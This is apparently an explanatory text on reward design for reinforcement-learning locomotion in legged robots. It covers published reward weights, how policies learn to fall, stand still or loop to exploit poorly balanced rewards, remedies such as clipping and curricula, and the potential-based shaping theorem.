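Squaring makes the penalties grow quickly. Suppose the robot had to raise every joint's torque from 5 to 11 N·m to speed up from 0.8 to 1.0 m/s. It would gain 0.22 points for speed and lose 0.23 for torque, so it would score slightly better by staying at 0.8 m/s. A policy that always walks a little below the commanded speed may therefore be correctly optimizing its reward.

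A motionless A1, like the toy robot in the first example, still earns the full turning reward of 0.75. The 0.03 points for velocity bring its total to 0.78, or 35 percent of the maximum of 2.25.

The robot alone does not determine the published weights. *Bridging the Gap* uses the same weights for the A1, the Go1 and the Go2, with a penalty of −2.0 on vertical speed. Zhong and colleagues, who also used a Go2, set this penalty to −0.02, which is about 67 times weaker relative to the weight on velocity tracking. The arm and the additional terms in their reward may account for some of the difference. But their weights for joint acceleration and change of action match those in *Bridging the Gap*, which suggests that designers often reuse numbers from earlier work.

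Weights can also change during a project. When Zhong and colleagues switched on the arm, they cut the weight on velocity tracking from 1.0 to 0.7 and on turning-rate tracking from 0.5 to 0.25, and doubled the penalty for departing from the desired body tilt. The robot now had to lean to help the arm reach, so following the speed command mattered less. They multiply every weight by the simulator's time step of 0.005 seconds, which shrinks all the terms equally and does not affect the trade-offs between them.

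### Four legs and two

Humanoids need more terms than quadrupeds. The weights below, all from *Bridging the Gap*, cover three small Unitree quadrupeds, two versions of the larger quadruped ANYmal, and two Unitree humanoids, the H1 and the G1. A dash means the reward does not contain the term.

| Term | A1, Go1, Go2 | ANYmal B, D | H1 | G1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity tracking | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
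| Turning-rate tracking | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Vertical speed | −2.0 | −2.0 | – | – |
| Roll and pitch rates | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Torques | −2 × 10⁻⁴ | −1 × 10⁻⁵ | – | −1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Joint accelerations | −2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | −2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | −1.25 × 10⁻⁷ | −1.25 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Change of action | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.005 |
| Air time | 0.01 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Collisions | – | −1.0 | – | – |
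| Foot slip | – | – | −0.25 | −0.1 |
| Tilt | – | – | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Joints near their limits | – | – | −1.0 | −1.0 (ankles) |
| Departure from default pose | – | – | −0.1 to −0.2 | −0.05 to −0.1 |
| Termination | – | – | −200 | −200 |

The torque weights differ mainly because the penalty squares the torque. A large humanoid's knee can easily exert 100 N·m. The penalty for that one joint would be 2.0 points a step with the A1's weight, which is the most the H1 can get for tracking, but only 0.0015 with the G1's weight.

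The pose terms cover joints that the tracking terms barely affect. A quadruped has 12 joints, all in its legs, while the simulated G1 has 37, including its fingers. A humanoid can walk at the right speed with its arms in almost any position, so the designer has to specify one. These penalties apply to the hips, torso and arms, and on the G1, the fingers.

The termination penalty of −200 makes sense given the discount factor. The H1 can earn at most about 2 points a step from tracking, so with the discount factor of 0.99 that the study used for PPO, it loses at most about 200 points of future reward when it falls. The penalty roughly doubles that loss. For SAC, the study used a discount factor of 0.97, which limits the lost reward to about 67 points, so the penalty is about three times as large. The quadrupeds have no termination penalty and lose only the future reward.

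On both humanoids, which have longer reward functions, SAC earned more reward than PPO. *Bridging the Gap* attributes this to the humanoids' denser and more structured rewards. On the G1, a high final reward did not always mean natural movement, even though the reward function has 18 weights. The paper concludes that the function may need revising.

### One reward for a thousand robots

If reward weights had to suit each body closely, every new robot would need a new reward. Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025) incidentally tested this in *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion*, which studied whether a policy trained on more bodies performs better on an unfamiliar one. They generated 1,012 simulated robots: 348 humanoids, 332 quadrupeds and 332 six-legged robots. The robots varied in size, limb length, how far their knees could bend and the number of knees per leg, from none to three.

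They trained a separate policy for almost every robot, using PPO and the same 18 reward terms. The same weights worked for all the robots, but the team adjusted four weights for the humanoids to improve gait style.

| Term | Weight | Changed for humanoids |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity tracking | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Turning-rate tracking | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Vertical speed | −2.0 | |
| Roll and pitch rates | −0.05 | |
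| Roll and pitch angles | −5.0 | |
| Departure from default pose | −14.4 | −43.2 |
| Joints near their angle limits | −120 | |
| Joints near their speed limits | −10 | |
| Joint accelerations | −5 × 10⁻⁶ | |
| Joint torques | −2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | |
| Change of action | −0.12 | |
| Second smoothness term | −0.12 | |
| Departure from normal body height | −30 | |
| Air time, compared with 0.5 s | 0.1 | |
| Left and right feet both in the air | −0.5 | |
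| Sideways distance between feet | −2.0 | |
| Force on the feet | −0.008 | −0.006 |
| Self-collision | −1.0 | |

A few design choices let one list of terms work for so many different robots. The joint terms are averages over the joints rather than sums, so a robot with twice as many joints does not get twice the penalty. Averaging also makes some of the weights look larger than they are. For a robot with 12 joints, a weight of −0.12 on the average change in action equals −0.01 on the sum, the same weight the A1 uses. The penalties also start at zero and grow during training, and the team found that this made the exact weights less critical.

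The reward still depends partly on the type of body, because the default pose differs for humanoids, quadrupeds and six-legged robots. The humanoid pose has the knees bent by 0.8 radians, about 46 degrees. Humanoids also needed more training, 42,500 rounds compared with 17,500 for the others. Their scores are not comparable with the others' even though the formula is the same, partly because humanoids put more force on the ground and so lose more points.

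The finished policies then served as teachers for one network that can control many bodies. That network walked on a real Go2 and a real H1, neither of which was among its training robots, though it did worse on the H1. This is good evidence that a designer can reuse one set of terms widely without tuning it for each robot. The evidence is weaker for rough terrain or unusual machines, because the generated robots were variations on three templates and walked only on flat ground. The study varied the number of robots but not the reward, so it does not show how many of the 18 terms were necessary.

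### Humanoid rewards with few terms

Several recent humanoid studies get by with much shorter lists. The reward that Seo and colleagues used for their 15-minute training consists of:

- tracking of the commanded velocity and turning rate;
- a term for the height of the swinging foot;
- a penalty for departing from the default pose;
- penalties for feet that cross or point in different directions;
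- an alive bonus on every step;
- a penalty for a torso that is not upright;
- a penalty for change of action.

The alive bonus works as it does in Hopper. The list has no terms for torque, joint acceleration, foot slip or collisions. With nearly the same terms, policies for the G1 and the Booster T1, another humanoid, learned to walk on rough ground in simulation while random pushes hit them every 5 to 10 seconds. When the pushes came every 1 to 3 seconds, the two faster algorithms still learned, but PPO struggled. The team also set the commanded velocity to zero 20 percent of the time so that the robots would learn to stand still instead of stepping in place.

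Researchers disagree about whether a short list of terms means less engineering. Seo and colleagues argue that fewer terms are easier to tune and that their terms carry over between robots and algorithms. *Bridging the Gap* describes their work as task-specific reward engineering that limits its use on new robots, and reports that SAC can match PPO with the older, longer rewards unchanged. The question remains open because neither study trained the same robot with the same algorithm on both a short and a long reward.

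A reward can also be short because the designer has supplied information in another form. *OmniRetarget* (2025) trains humanoids to copy recorded movements, including handling objects, with only five reward terms and no tuning, and the policies work on a real robot. Earlier systems of this kind added terms, such as one for how long a foot stays in the air, to make up for errors in the recordings. *OmniRetarget* instead produces clean recordings that already show when each foot should lift.

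Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *STRIDE*, had a different reason to rewrite the reward. They want humanoids to learn on the physical machine, without a simulator to supply the true speed of the body. A robot's motion sensor measures acceleration, so their reward is built on acceleration. It starts from a reference velocity that climbs toward the commanded one by at most 0.75 m/s every second. A simple controller compares this reference with the robot's own running estimate of its speed and calculates a goal acceleration g. The main term is

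α(2g − α) / 0.75²

where α is the measured acceleration. The term is largest when α equals g, and it is exactly zero for a robot that stands still. Since the body speeds up and slows down within every stride, Bohlinger and Peters smooth both quantities over about a quarter of a second.

At a steady walking speed the acceleration is zero, and so is this term. A second term therefore rewards the robot for keeping its own estimate of its velocity close to the reference velocity. It uses an exponential kernel whose width grows with the commanded speed. At the test command of 0.5 m/s, a motionless robot gets 2 percent of this term's maximum once the reference has reached full speed. A kernel with the A1's fixed width would give it 37 percent.

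The acceleration term has weight 10 and the holding term weight 5. The other terms are small penalties for turning, leaning, moving the upper body away from its default pose and changing actions abruptly, plus a penalty of 2 for a fall. Every term except the fall penalty is multiplied by the time step of 0.02 seconds, so the fall penalty equals the most reward the robot can get from the holding term in 0.4 seconds. For the H1 in *Bridging the Gap*, the fall penalty equals the reward for two seconds of perfect tracking.

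In simulation, the G1 and the T1 both learned to walk after about 13 minutes of experience and eventually reached 0.48 m/s. In *STRIDE*, a single simulated robot collected all the experience, at fifty time steps a second, and fell about 440 times in the process. The 13 minutes are therefore not comparable with the 15 minutes of Seo and colleagues, which are computing time with thousands of simulated robots practising at once. Bohlinger and Peters did only two training runs per robot in this setup.

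Their other experiments kept the reward fixed and changed how the robot learned. By default, stiff joint controllers made the effect of each action more predictable, and the algorithm learned from mirror images of the robot's experience. Without either of these, only five of ten runs learned to walk within 83 minutes, and the successful ones took 49 minutes on average on the G1 and 82 on the T1. When a reward appears to fail, the cause may therefore be elsewhere in the setup.

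Bohlinger and Peters did not compare their reward with ordinary velocity tracking, and they have not yet used it on a physical robot. The simulated sensor had no noise or bias, but they expect accumulating sensor errors to affect the holding term on a real robot.

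## Why do walking rewards produce standing, falling and strange gaits?

A policy can earn a high reward without walking properly, even when the reward terms look sensible. Some robots learn to drop to the floor immediately, some learn to stand still, and others reach the right speed with a gait the engineers didn't want. Adding up the reward terms explains each behaviour.

### Falling to escape the penalties

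Suppose the penalties outweigh the tracking reward early in training, so the robot loses a net 0.5 points at every step. A robot that falls at step 10 ends its episode having lost 5 points, while one that stays up for 1,000 steps loses 500. The best policy is to fall immediately, and falling is easy to learn. A discount factor of 0.99 narrows the gap, but falling at step 10 still loses only about 4.8 points, compared with nearly 50 for staying up.

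*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for learning algorithms, reduces the problem to three states. The agent can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out, or step into the third, which ends the episode. It should keep moving if every step earns +1 and leave at once if every step earns −1.

*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) found the same effect in a pole-balancing task, where termination combined with negative rewards created a false optimum of ending the attempt as early as possible. According to the paper, earlier work had not stressed this danger enough. It recommends an alive bonus or a penalty on the final step.

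*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) gave a simulated biped 0.2 points per step for this reason. Even with this bonus, a stationary biped that loses more than 0.2 points per step to penalties would do better by falling.

A fall penalty has to exceed the points the robot would lose by continuing. In the example above, losing 0.5 points a step forever adds up to 50 points after discounting, so any penalty larger than 50 removes the incentive to fall. *LEAP* (2026), which trains a four-legged robot to find its way to a goal, subtracts 2.5 points for a fall and 0.002 points for each time step. The robot therefore loses as many points from a fall as from 1,250 time steps of delay. The penalty also exceeds what the robot can earn from progress in a successful episode, which is at most 1 point.

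When rewards are positive, ending the episode after a fall discourages falling. In *DeepMimic* (2018), which trained simulated characters to copy recorded movements, a character that falls gets zero reward for the rest of the episode. Ending the episode also keeps the training data useful, because most early data would otherwise show characters struggling on the ground.

### Standing still

Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step for staying upright and 1 more for walking at the commanded speed. If it stands for 1,000 steps, it collects 1,000 points. An early attempt to walk earns 2 points a step but may end in a fall after 50 steps, for a total of 100. With a discount factor of 0.99, standing is worth about 100 points and the attempt about 79, so the robot still has to walk for 69 steps to beat standing indefinitely.

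PPO therefore makes stepping less likely. As the policy steps less, it gathers less of the experience it needs to learn to walk. Training can end with a policy that just stands, even though walking well would give twice the reward.

Li and colleagues found that the two-legged robot Cassie could collect part of its reward by holding a pose. *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (2025) describes a similar problem for robots assembled from separate legs, where a motionless robot gets the best possible score for smooth actions and for not turning.

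A robot that can walk may still stop when it reaches difficult ground. In *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026), a policy trained from scratch tended to stop in front of stepping stones and balance beams to avoid falling. It never learned to cross them with only the usual exponential speed reward.

Discounting can also lead a robot to stand for most of the episode and then sprint. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) rewarded a robot at the end of the episode for reaching a target, and penalised effort throughout. Walking incurs larger penalties than standing, and discounting shrinks a penalty more the later it comes. At a discount factor of 0.99, delaying a penalty by 200 steps reduces it to 13 percent of its size. The policy learned to wait until the last moment and then run. It could also learn to jump or lean toward the target just before time ran out.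 A real robot would crash if it did this, because no reset would follow.

### Strange gaits

A reward for speed does little to determine how a robot moves. Under the Walker2D reward described earlier, a smooth walk at 3 m/s with all six motors at half power earns 3.9985 points per step. A hop on one leg at the same speed, with every motor at full power, earns 3.994. The difference is about a tenth of a percent, so training may well settle on whichever gait it finds first.

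The best-known case is *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (Heess et al., 2017), which rewarded simulated bodies mainly for forward speed, with a small penalty for torque. The humanoid also received a constant reward for not falling and a penalty for straying from the centre of the track. The team wanted to know whether varied terrain could replace careful reward design.

A simpler body, a two-legged walker confined to a plane, learned to jump hurdles nearly as tall as itself without any reward for jumping, and it did so consistently across training runs. The humanoid, with 21 actuated joints, often learned what Heess and colleagues call "entertaining but visually unsatisfactory gaits". Its gait varied a lot between runs that differed only in their random starting point. Some of the odd gaits scored worse than the natural-looking ones, which suggests that training had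 got stuck. Others scored just as well, so more training on the same reward would not push the humanoid away from them.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) report in *Experience-Learning Inspired Two-Step Reward Method for Efficient Legged Locomotion Learning* that a six-legged robot often neglects two of its legs because four are enough to follow the commanded speed.

Designers can forbid a particular behaviour by ending the episode when it appears. *Reference-Free Humanoid Skateboarding via Termination-Shaped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a humanoid to keep one foot on a skateboard and push with the other. One rule ends the episode if both feet are on the board, which stops the robot from just standing on it. Another ends it if the body drops too low, which rules out crouching and split-legged crawling. Each rule blocks only the behaviour it describes, so the designer has to anticipate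 or observe every unwanted one.

### Keeping the total above zero

The simplest repair for falls that look deliberate is to replace any negative total reward with zero. The robot that was losing 0.5 points a step then loses nothing by staying up, and it earns reward once its total rises above zero. The *legged robot config* of LeggedGym-Ex, a training framework for legged robots, enables this clipping by default.

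Clipping a negative total reward to zero discards information about how bad the behaviour was. If a robot earns 0.5 points for tracking, it scores zero whether its penalties total 1 point or 5, so the clipped reward doesn't favour the gentler movement. A termination penalty inside the clipped sum can be lost in the same way, so the designer has to add it after clipping.

*Shape Your Body* (2026), which trained walking policies for 50 different robots, puts one small alive bonus inside the clipped sum and another outside it. Each has a weight of 0.05, compared with a maximum of 3 for tracking. The outer bonus still rewards a robot for staying up when its other reward terms add up to less than zero.

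*Curriculum-Based Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Jumping* (2024) multiplies instead of clipping:

R = r⁺ · exp(−‖r⁻‖² / σ)

Here r⁺ is the positive reward, r⁻ collects the penalties, and σ sets how much they reduce the total. If σ is 4, the robot with 0.5 points of positive reward keeps 0.39 when its penalties are 1, and 0.001 when they are 5. The total never goes below zero, and gentler movement always scores better. The drawback is that the reduction is proportional to the positive reward, so a robot that earns almost none loses almost nothing by thrashing about.

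### Raising the penalties gradually

Another approach is to phase in the penalties as the robot learns to walk. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion*, the study of about a thousand generated robots, multiplies every penalty by a coefficient between 0 and 1. The coefficient rises by 0.01 when a robot completes an episode without falling and keeps its average speed error below 0.4 m/s, and drops by 0.01 otherwise. The full penalties therefore apply only after at least 100 successful episodes, and standing still does not count as success when the commanded speed is above 0.4 m/s.

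The metamachine study used a fixed schedule. It gave the turning term a weight of 0.2 for the first 200,000 steps, so that the robot would learn to walk at all, and 0.4 for the next 200,000, so that it would walk straight. For a robot on a bicycle, *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changed some weights after a set number of training rounds and others only once the robot could follow its reference motion.

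Changing the reward weights during training makes the critic's predictions wrong, because it learned to predict returns under the old weights. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a textbook, warns that abrupt changes can also create loopholes or leave the policy fitted to an intermediate goal. For example, a robot that learns to shuffle while shuffling is unpenalized may keep shuffling after a penalty is added, because every small change to its gait makes it stumble. The textbook advises designers to measure performance on the final task throughout training and to log each reward component separately.

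### Widening the speed kernel

*Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Quadruped Locomotion* (2024) uses a much wider reward function than the usual exponential kernel, so that a robot's first slow steps earn more reward. Any speed from the target to twice the target earns full reward. Below the target, the reward falls linearly to zero, which it reaches when the robot walks backwards at the target speed.

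With a target of 1 m/s, the wide formula gives a robot 50 percent of the maximum reward for standing still and only another 5 percent for speeding up from 0 to 0.1 m/s. Under the A1's kernel, standing still earns 2 percent and the same increase in speed adds another 2 percent. The wide formula is also less precise, because a robot told to walk at 1 m/s gets no less reward for running at 2 m/s.

*Light-Loco-Parkour* kept its exponential term and added a bonus for any forward speed within a band around the command. A robot crossing the stepping stones slowly can earn the bonus without matching the command exactly. The band has to exclude zero, or the robot would earn the bonus by standing still. Other designers reward a robot for getting closer to a goal position, but this robot cannot track its position.

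### Different weights for each stage

Li and colleagues trained Cassie in three stages. The robot first learned one fixed task, such as walking forward, then a range of commands, and finally a range of simulated physics. Each of their 12 reward components lies between 0 and 1, and they divide the weights by their sum, so a group's share of the weights is also its share of the maximum reward. Adding up their published weights gives these shares:

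| Skill and stage | Copying a reference motion | Completing the task | Moving smoothly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, stage 1 | 35% | 47% | 18% |
| Walking, stages 2 and 3 | 29% | 46% | 24% |
| Jumping, stage 1 | 43% | 41% | 16% |
| Jumping, stages 2 and 3 | 23% | 52% | 25% |

The smoothness rewards start with low weights because a robot can earn nearly all of them by standing still. In walking, the weight on soft footfalls rises from 3 to 10 after the first stage. In jumping, the weight on small changes of action rises from 0 to 10. The reference motion for jumping clearly matters most at the start, when the robot needs an example, and less once it has to jump to targets that the example does not cover. For walking, the task terms outweigh the reference from the beginning, although Li and colleagues describe imitation as the priority in stage 1.

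Even these weights did not reliably prevent standing, so the team added two termination rules. An episode ends if the feet are too far from their height in the reference motion, or if the robot is too far from where its commands should have taken it. For example, if the command is 1 m/s and the tolerance is half a metre, a motionless robot's episode ends after half a second. Without the foot-height rule, Cassie tended to stay on the ground early in training when it should have been learning to run or jump. In later stages, the team loosened the foot-height rule and tightened the position rule.

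This takes many settings. Across three skills and two sets of weights, 24 of the 72 weights differ from the default, and the tolerances also change.

### Prescribing each footfall

Gait-timing terms tell the robot when each foot should be on the ground. Li, Wu and colleagues used them to stop their six-legged robot from neglecting two legs. The schedule is a tripod gait, in which three feet support the body while the other three swing. For each foot, the reward is

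4(1 − C) · exp(−f² / σ₁) + 4C · exp(−v² / σ₂)

where C is 1 when the foot should be on the ground and 0 when it should be in the air, f is the force on the foot, and v is its horizontal speed. A foot earns the most by bearing no load during its swing and by not sliding during its support phase. A leg that the robot holds permanently in the air loses reward during every support phase, because its foot travels along with the body. Two further terms cover where each foot lands and how high it lifts.

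These timing terms can dominate the reward. Summed over six feet, they reach 24 points, compared with 1.8 for following the commanded speed and turning rate. A robot that stands still would earn roughly 12 points from them, since three of its feet match the schedule at any moment.

*MPC-Injection* (2026) uses a reward for a four-legged trot, in which diagonal pairs of feet alternate, that gives a robot nothing for standing still. It takes the share of feet that match the schedule, subtracts one half, doubles the result and replaces negative values with zero. Four matching feet score 1, three score 0.5, and two score 0. A standing robot always has two of its four feet in the right state, so it scores 0. The trot reward has a weight of 1.35, so it counts less than the speed term, which has a weight of 4.

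A contact schedule produces a tidy gait but makes the robot less flexible. If the robot trips, the best recovery may be an extra step that the schedule penalises. Li and colleagues argue in the Cassie study that prescribed contacts keep a robot from choosing the footfalls that would make it most stable. They point out that an earlier Cassie controller built this way needed separate follow-up work for sharp turns, carrying loads, and switching between standing and running.

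A less restrictive way to get an even gait is to prescribe symmetry without prescribing timing. *Learning Symmetric and Low-Energy Locomotion* (2018) added a term encouraging symmetric actions to the learning algorithm's objective and left the reward unchanged. During training, a supporting force held the character up and weakened as the character improved. In simulation, bodies with two, four and six legs learned symmetric, low-energy gaits that changed with speed.

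### Copying recorded movement

A natural walk is hard to describe with a formula but easy to record. Heess, Merel and Wang (2017) acknowledged in *Producing flexible behaviours in simulated environments* that movements learned from scratch "often do not look human-like", and presented imitation of recorded human motion as a companion method.

The most direct version compares the robot with a reference motion frame by frame. At each moment t, Cassie earns a reward of the form exp(−α‖q − q_ref(t)‖), where q holds its motor positions, q_ref(t) holds the positions in the reference, and α sets how quickly the reward falls as the two diverge. The walking references were 1,331 gaits computed from a model of the robot. The running reference was adapted from a single recording of a human, and the jumping reference from an animator's drawing of one jump on the spot.

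The other version trains a second network, the *discriminator*, as a judge of style. It receives short transitions from one moment to the next, and learns to output 1 for transitions from the recordings and −1 for those from the policy. The robot's style reward is

max(0, 1 − 0.25(D − 1)²)

where D is the discriminator's output. A movement that passes for a recording earns 1, an uncertain verdict of 0 earns 0.75, and an obvious mismatch earns 0. The robot does not have to be at a particular point in the recording at a particular time, so it can adjust its steps to the ground.

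Once their robot could walk with a tripod gait on flat ground, Li, Wu and colleagues recorded 9.6 seconds of its movement. In the second half of training, on rough terrain, they used that recording as the reference motion in place of the timing terms. This avoids having to fit an animal's movements to a machine with different legs. They also applied the method to four-legged robots, and a policy trained this way walked on a real Unitree Go1.

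In *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding*, Heyrman, Li and colleagues (2025) write that frame-by-frame tracking reproduces a movement precisely but usually fails on movements outside the training set, while a learned judge generalises better but is less precise. Their own system rewards precise tracking and tries to improve generalisation through the policy's inputs. Before training, they adapt each recording to the robot's body and discard movements it cannot make, such as a dog's strong bending of the spine. The reward measures how closely the robot matches this adapted version. The policy receives only the raw recording and has to learn to adapt it, so the trained robot can copy a new movement without the separate adaptation step.

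The team trained policies for two humanoids and a four-legged robot, and held out a fifth of the recordings for testing. The policies tracked movements better than earlier designs. With no further training, a real Fourier N1 humanoid followed human movements and a real ANYmal D followed a dog's. The comparison tested ways of encoding motion, so it supports the encoder more than the reward.

The humanoid robot company Figure also used a human reference in *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025). It rewarded its Figure 02 robot for mimicking human walking trajectories, to get heel strikes, toe-offs and arms that swing in time with the legs. Other reward terms covered commanded speed, power consumption and robustness to pushes and uneven ground. Ten robots then walked on the same network without individual adjustment. The company published no weights, fall rates or comparison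 with a policy trained without the human reference, so outsiders cannot tell how much the reference contributed.

### Gaits that work only in simulation

A simulated motor can reverse direction many times a second without overheating or wearing out its gears. Real motors respond late, have limited torque and flex the parts around them. A gait that relies on rapid vibration or one perfectly timed burst of torque can earn full reward in simulation but fail on the real robot's first step. *Genesis backflip*, a small open-source project, includes only the basic rewards needed to teach a simulated Unitree Go2 a backflip. According to its instructions, a policy for the real robot needs additional terms to regularise the motion and reduce torque peaks.

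The standard penalties on joint acceleration, changes of action and foot force mainly protect the hardware. Penalties near a motor's torque or speed limit do too, by leaving some margin in case the real motor is weaker than its model. A simulated robot would walk just as far without these penalties. Some of the limit penalties are less likely to cause standing than the usual squared ones. *Shape Your Body* has a term that penalises joint speed only above 90 percent of the motor's maximum, so ordinary steps do not trigger it. The bicycle study has a stricter rule that ends the episode when a motor exceeds its rated torque, speed or power.

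No reward term can correct incorrect friction in a simulator, so designers also randomise the simulator's physics. In Cassie's third training stage, ground friction varied tenfold, the mass of each body part ranged from 50 to 150 percent of its normal value, and signals arrived up to 25 milliseconds late. Figure also randomised its simulated robots and added a fast torque controller to the real one. Successful transfer to real robots in these projects is therefore weak evidence that any single reward term helped.

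Randomisation can also bring back the standing problem, because attempts to walk end sooner when the floor may be slippery and the legs may be heavy. For this reason, the metamachine team started with mild randomisation and widened it only after the robot could walk. Li and colleagues left randomisation until last, and warn that random pushes during jump training can stop Cassie from learning to jump.

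## When can a hint be added without changing the best behaviour?

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

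On a circle with a 30-metre radius, half of each lap brings the bicycle about 60 metres closer to a distant goal, and the other half takes it 60 metres back. If each metre of approach earns 1 point and there is no penalty for moving away, every lap earns about 60 points.

### A loop that earns points

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides, reduces the problem to four places in a row, with the goal just beyond the fourth. Each move between places costs 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100, with no discounting. From the first place, the best ride is straight to the goal, for 97 points. Now suppose the designer adds 3 points for every move forward:

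| | Task reward | With a bonus for approach | With an equal charge for retreat |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move forward | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| One move back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Forward and back again | −2 | +1 | −2 |

With the bonus alone, the straight ride earns 106 points, but each detour forward and back adds a point, so without a time limit the best behaviour is never to arrive. With an equal penalty for retreating, a detour loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added any hint.

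Other hints create the same kind of loop. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a soccer robot that gets a bonus for getting the ball, so it vibrates against the ball instead of trying to score. Giving the bonus only once stops the repetition, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a one-time bonus can still change which route is best. For example, if reaching a checkpoint adds 20 points, any detour to it that loses fewer than 20 points elsewhere increases the total reward.

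### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned the charge for retreat into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which estimates how promising the state is. The shaping reward for moving from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The theorem is that adding F to the task reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged, whatever potential the designer chooses. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* trace a similar result to Porteus in 1975.

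The proof only requires adding up the shaping rewards. Over three steps, with the usual discounting, they come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential between the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, leaving γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) after an episode of T steps. If the potential is zero when the episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the ranking of all policies stays the same.

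In Klassen's example, the potentials of the four places are 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal's potential is also 9. The straight ride now earns 106 points, and a ride with one detour earns 104. Both totals are 9 points higher than under the task reward alone, so the straight ride keeps its lead of 2.

Ng and colleagues stated the theorem for policies that observe the full state, but a real robot never does. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, note that the cancellation happens in every episode regardless of what the policy observes. A designer can therefore compute the potential from information the policy doesn't have, such as a complete map, without losing the guarantee.

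Any hint that does not have this form changes the best policy in at least one possible task. It may still be harmless in the task at hand, but the designer has to show that from what they know about that task.

### Why the potential must be zero at the end

Klassen's goal can keep its 9 points because every ride ends in the same place. Most robots and cars can end an episode in several ways, so any potential left at the end favours some endings over others.

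Suppose the potential is the number of metres a robot has travelled, and the task reward subtracts 5 points for a fall. Ignoring discounting, a robot that falls after 10 metres gets 10 points from shaping and loses 5 for the fall, so it finishes with 5. A robot that stands still at the start finishes with 0, even though its task reward is higher. Setting the potential to zero after a fall removes the 10 shaping points on the last step.

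*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) credits this condition to a 2017 paper by Grześ and adds that the guarantee holds even if the designer improves the potential during training. Unlike a fall, a time limit that exists only to keep training manageable does not really end the task, so Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep the ordinary potential when an episode reaches that limit. Their limit is 324 steps, and with γ at 0.99 the discounted potential left over at the end is at most about 4 percent of the largest potential.

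When potentials are negative, as they are when Φ is minus the distance to the goal, the zero rule gives an immediate reward for ending the episode, even in failure. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid world, the potential rises from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, and stepping into lava also ends the episode. Halfway to the goal, a step into lava raises the straight-line potential from −0.5 to 0 and earns about 0.5 points at once, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Both routes collect the same total shaping over the whole episode, so lava is never the better choice, but an untrained policy encounters the large immediate reward first. In the first 500,000 training steps, 53 percent of episodes ended in lava with this potential, compared with 23 percent without any hint.

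That matters little in simulation. On a physical robot, each of those deaths would be a fall or a collision.

### A guarantee about the best policy, not about learning

The theorem holds whether or not the potential is useful. According to Klassen, the ideal choice is the *optimal value function*, the return that the best policy would collect from each state. With this potential, the best policy collects a total of zero from every state, and each wrong move brings an immediate loss. But a designer who knew that function would already have solved the task, so in practice the potential is a rough estimate of it. For a grid where each move succeeds 80 percent of the time, Ng and colleagues used minus the number of moves to the goal divided by 0.8 as the potential.

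Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several simpler algorithms, shaping with a potential has the same effect as using that potential for the initial estimate of each state's value. Sutton and Barto advise designers to put their knowledge in these initial estimates. Something similar holds for PPO. If the critic has learned the task's values minus the potential, its errors are the same with and without the hint, so the hint can help only while the critic is still wrong.

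*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that even adding a constant to every potential can change how learning goes. The constant doesn't affect the preferences between states, but it changes which steps earn a positive reward.

In 160 PPO runs, Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested how much the choice of potential matters. An agent had to cross a 9-by-9 grid through the only gap in a line of lava or, in an easier task, a wall. It could observe only a 7-by-7 or 5-by-5 patch around itself. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and another used the length of the shortest open path. A third hint, like the bicycle's bonus, rewarded only movement toward the goal. The table gives the average success rate over all of training, with each figure based on ten runs.

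| Hint | Lava, 7×7 view | Lava, 5×5 view | Wall, 5×5 view |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 44% | 94% |
| Straight-line potential | 45% | 45% | 82% |
| Shortest-path potential | 84% | 79% | 65% |
| Bonus for approach only | 0% | not tested | not tested |

The approach bonus also scored zero on the wall task with the wider view, so none of its 20 runs learned the task. Those agents moved in loops in nearly every test episode. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares forever is worth about 2 points after discounting, whereas the goal is worth at most 1.

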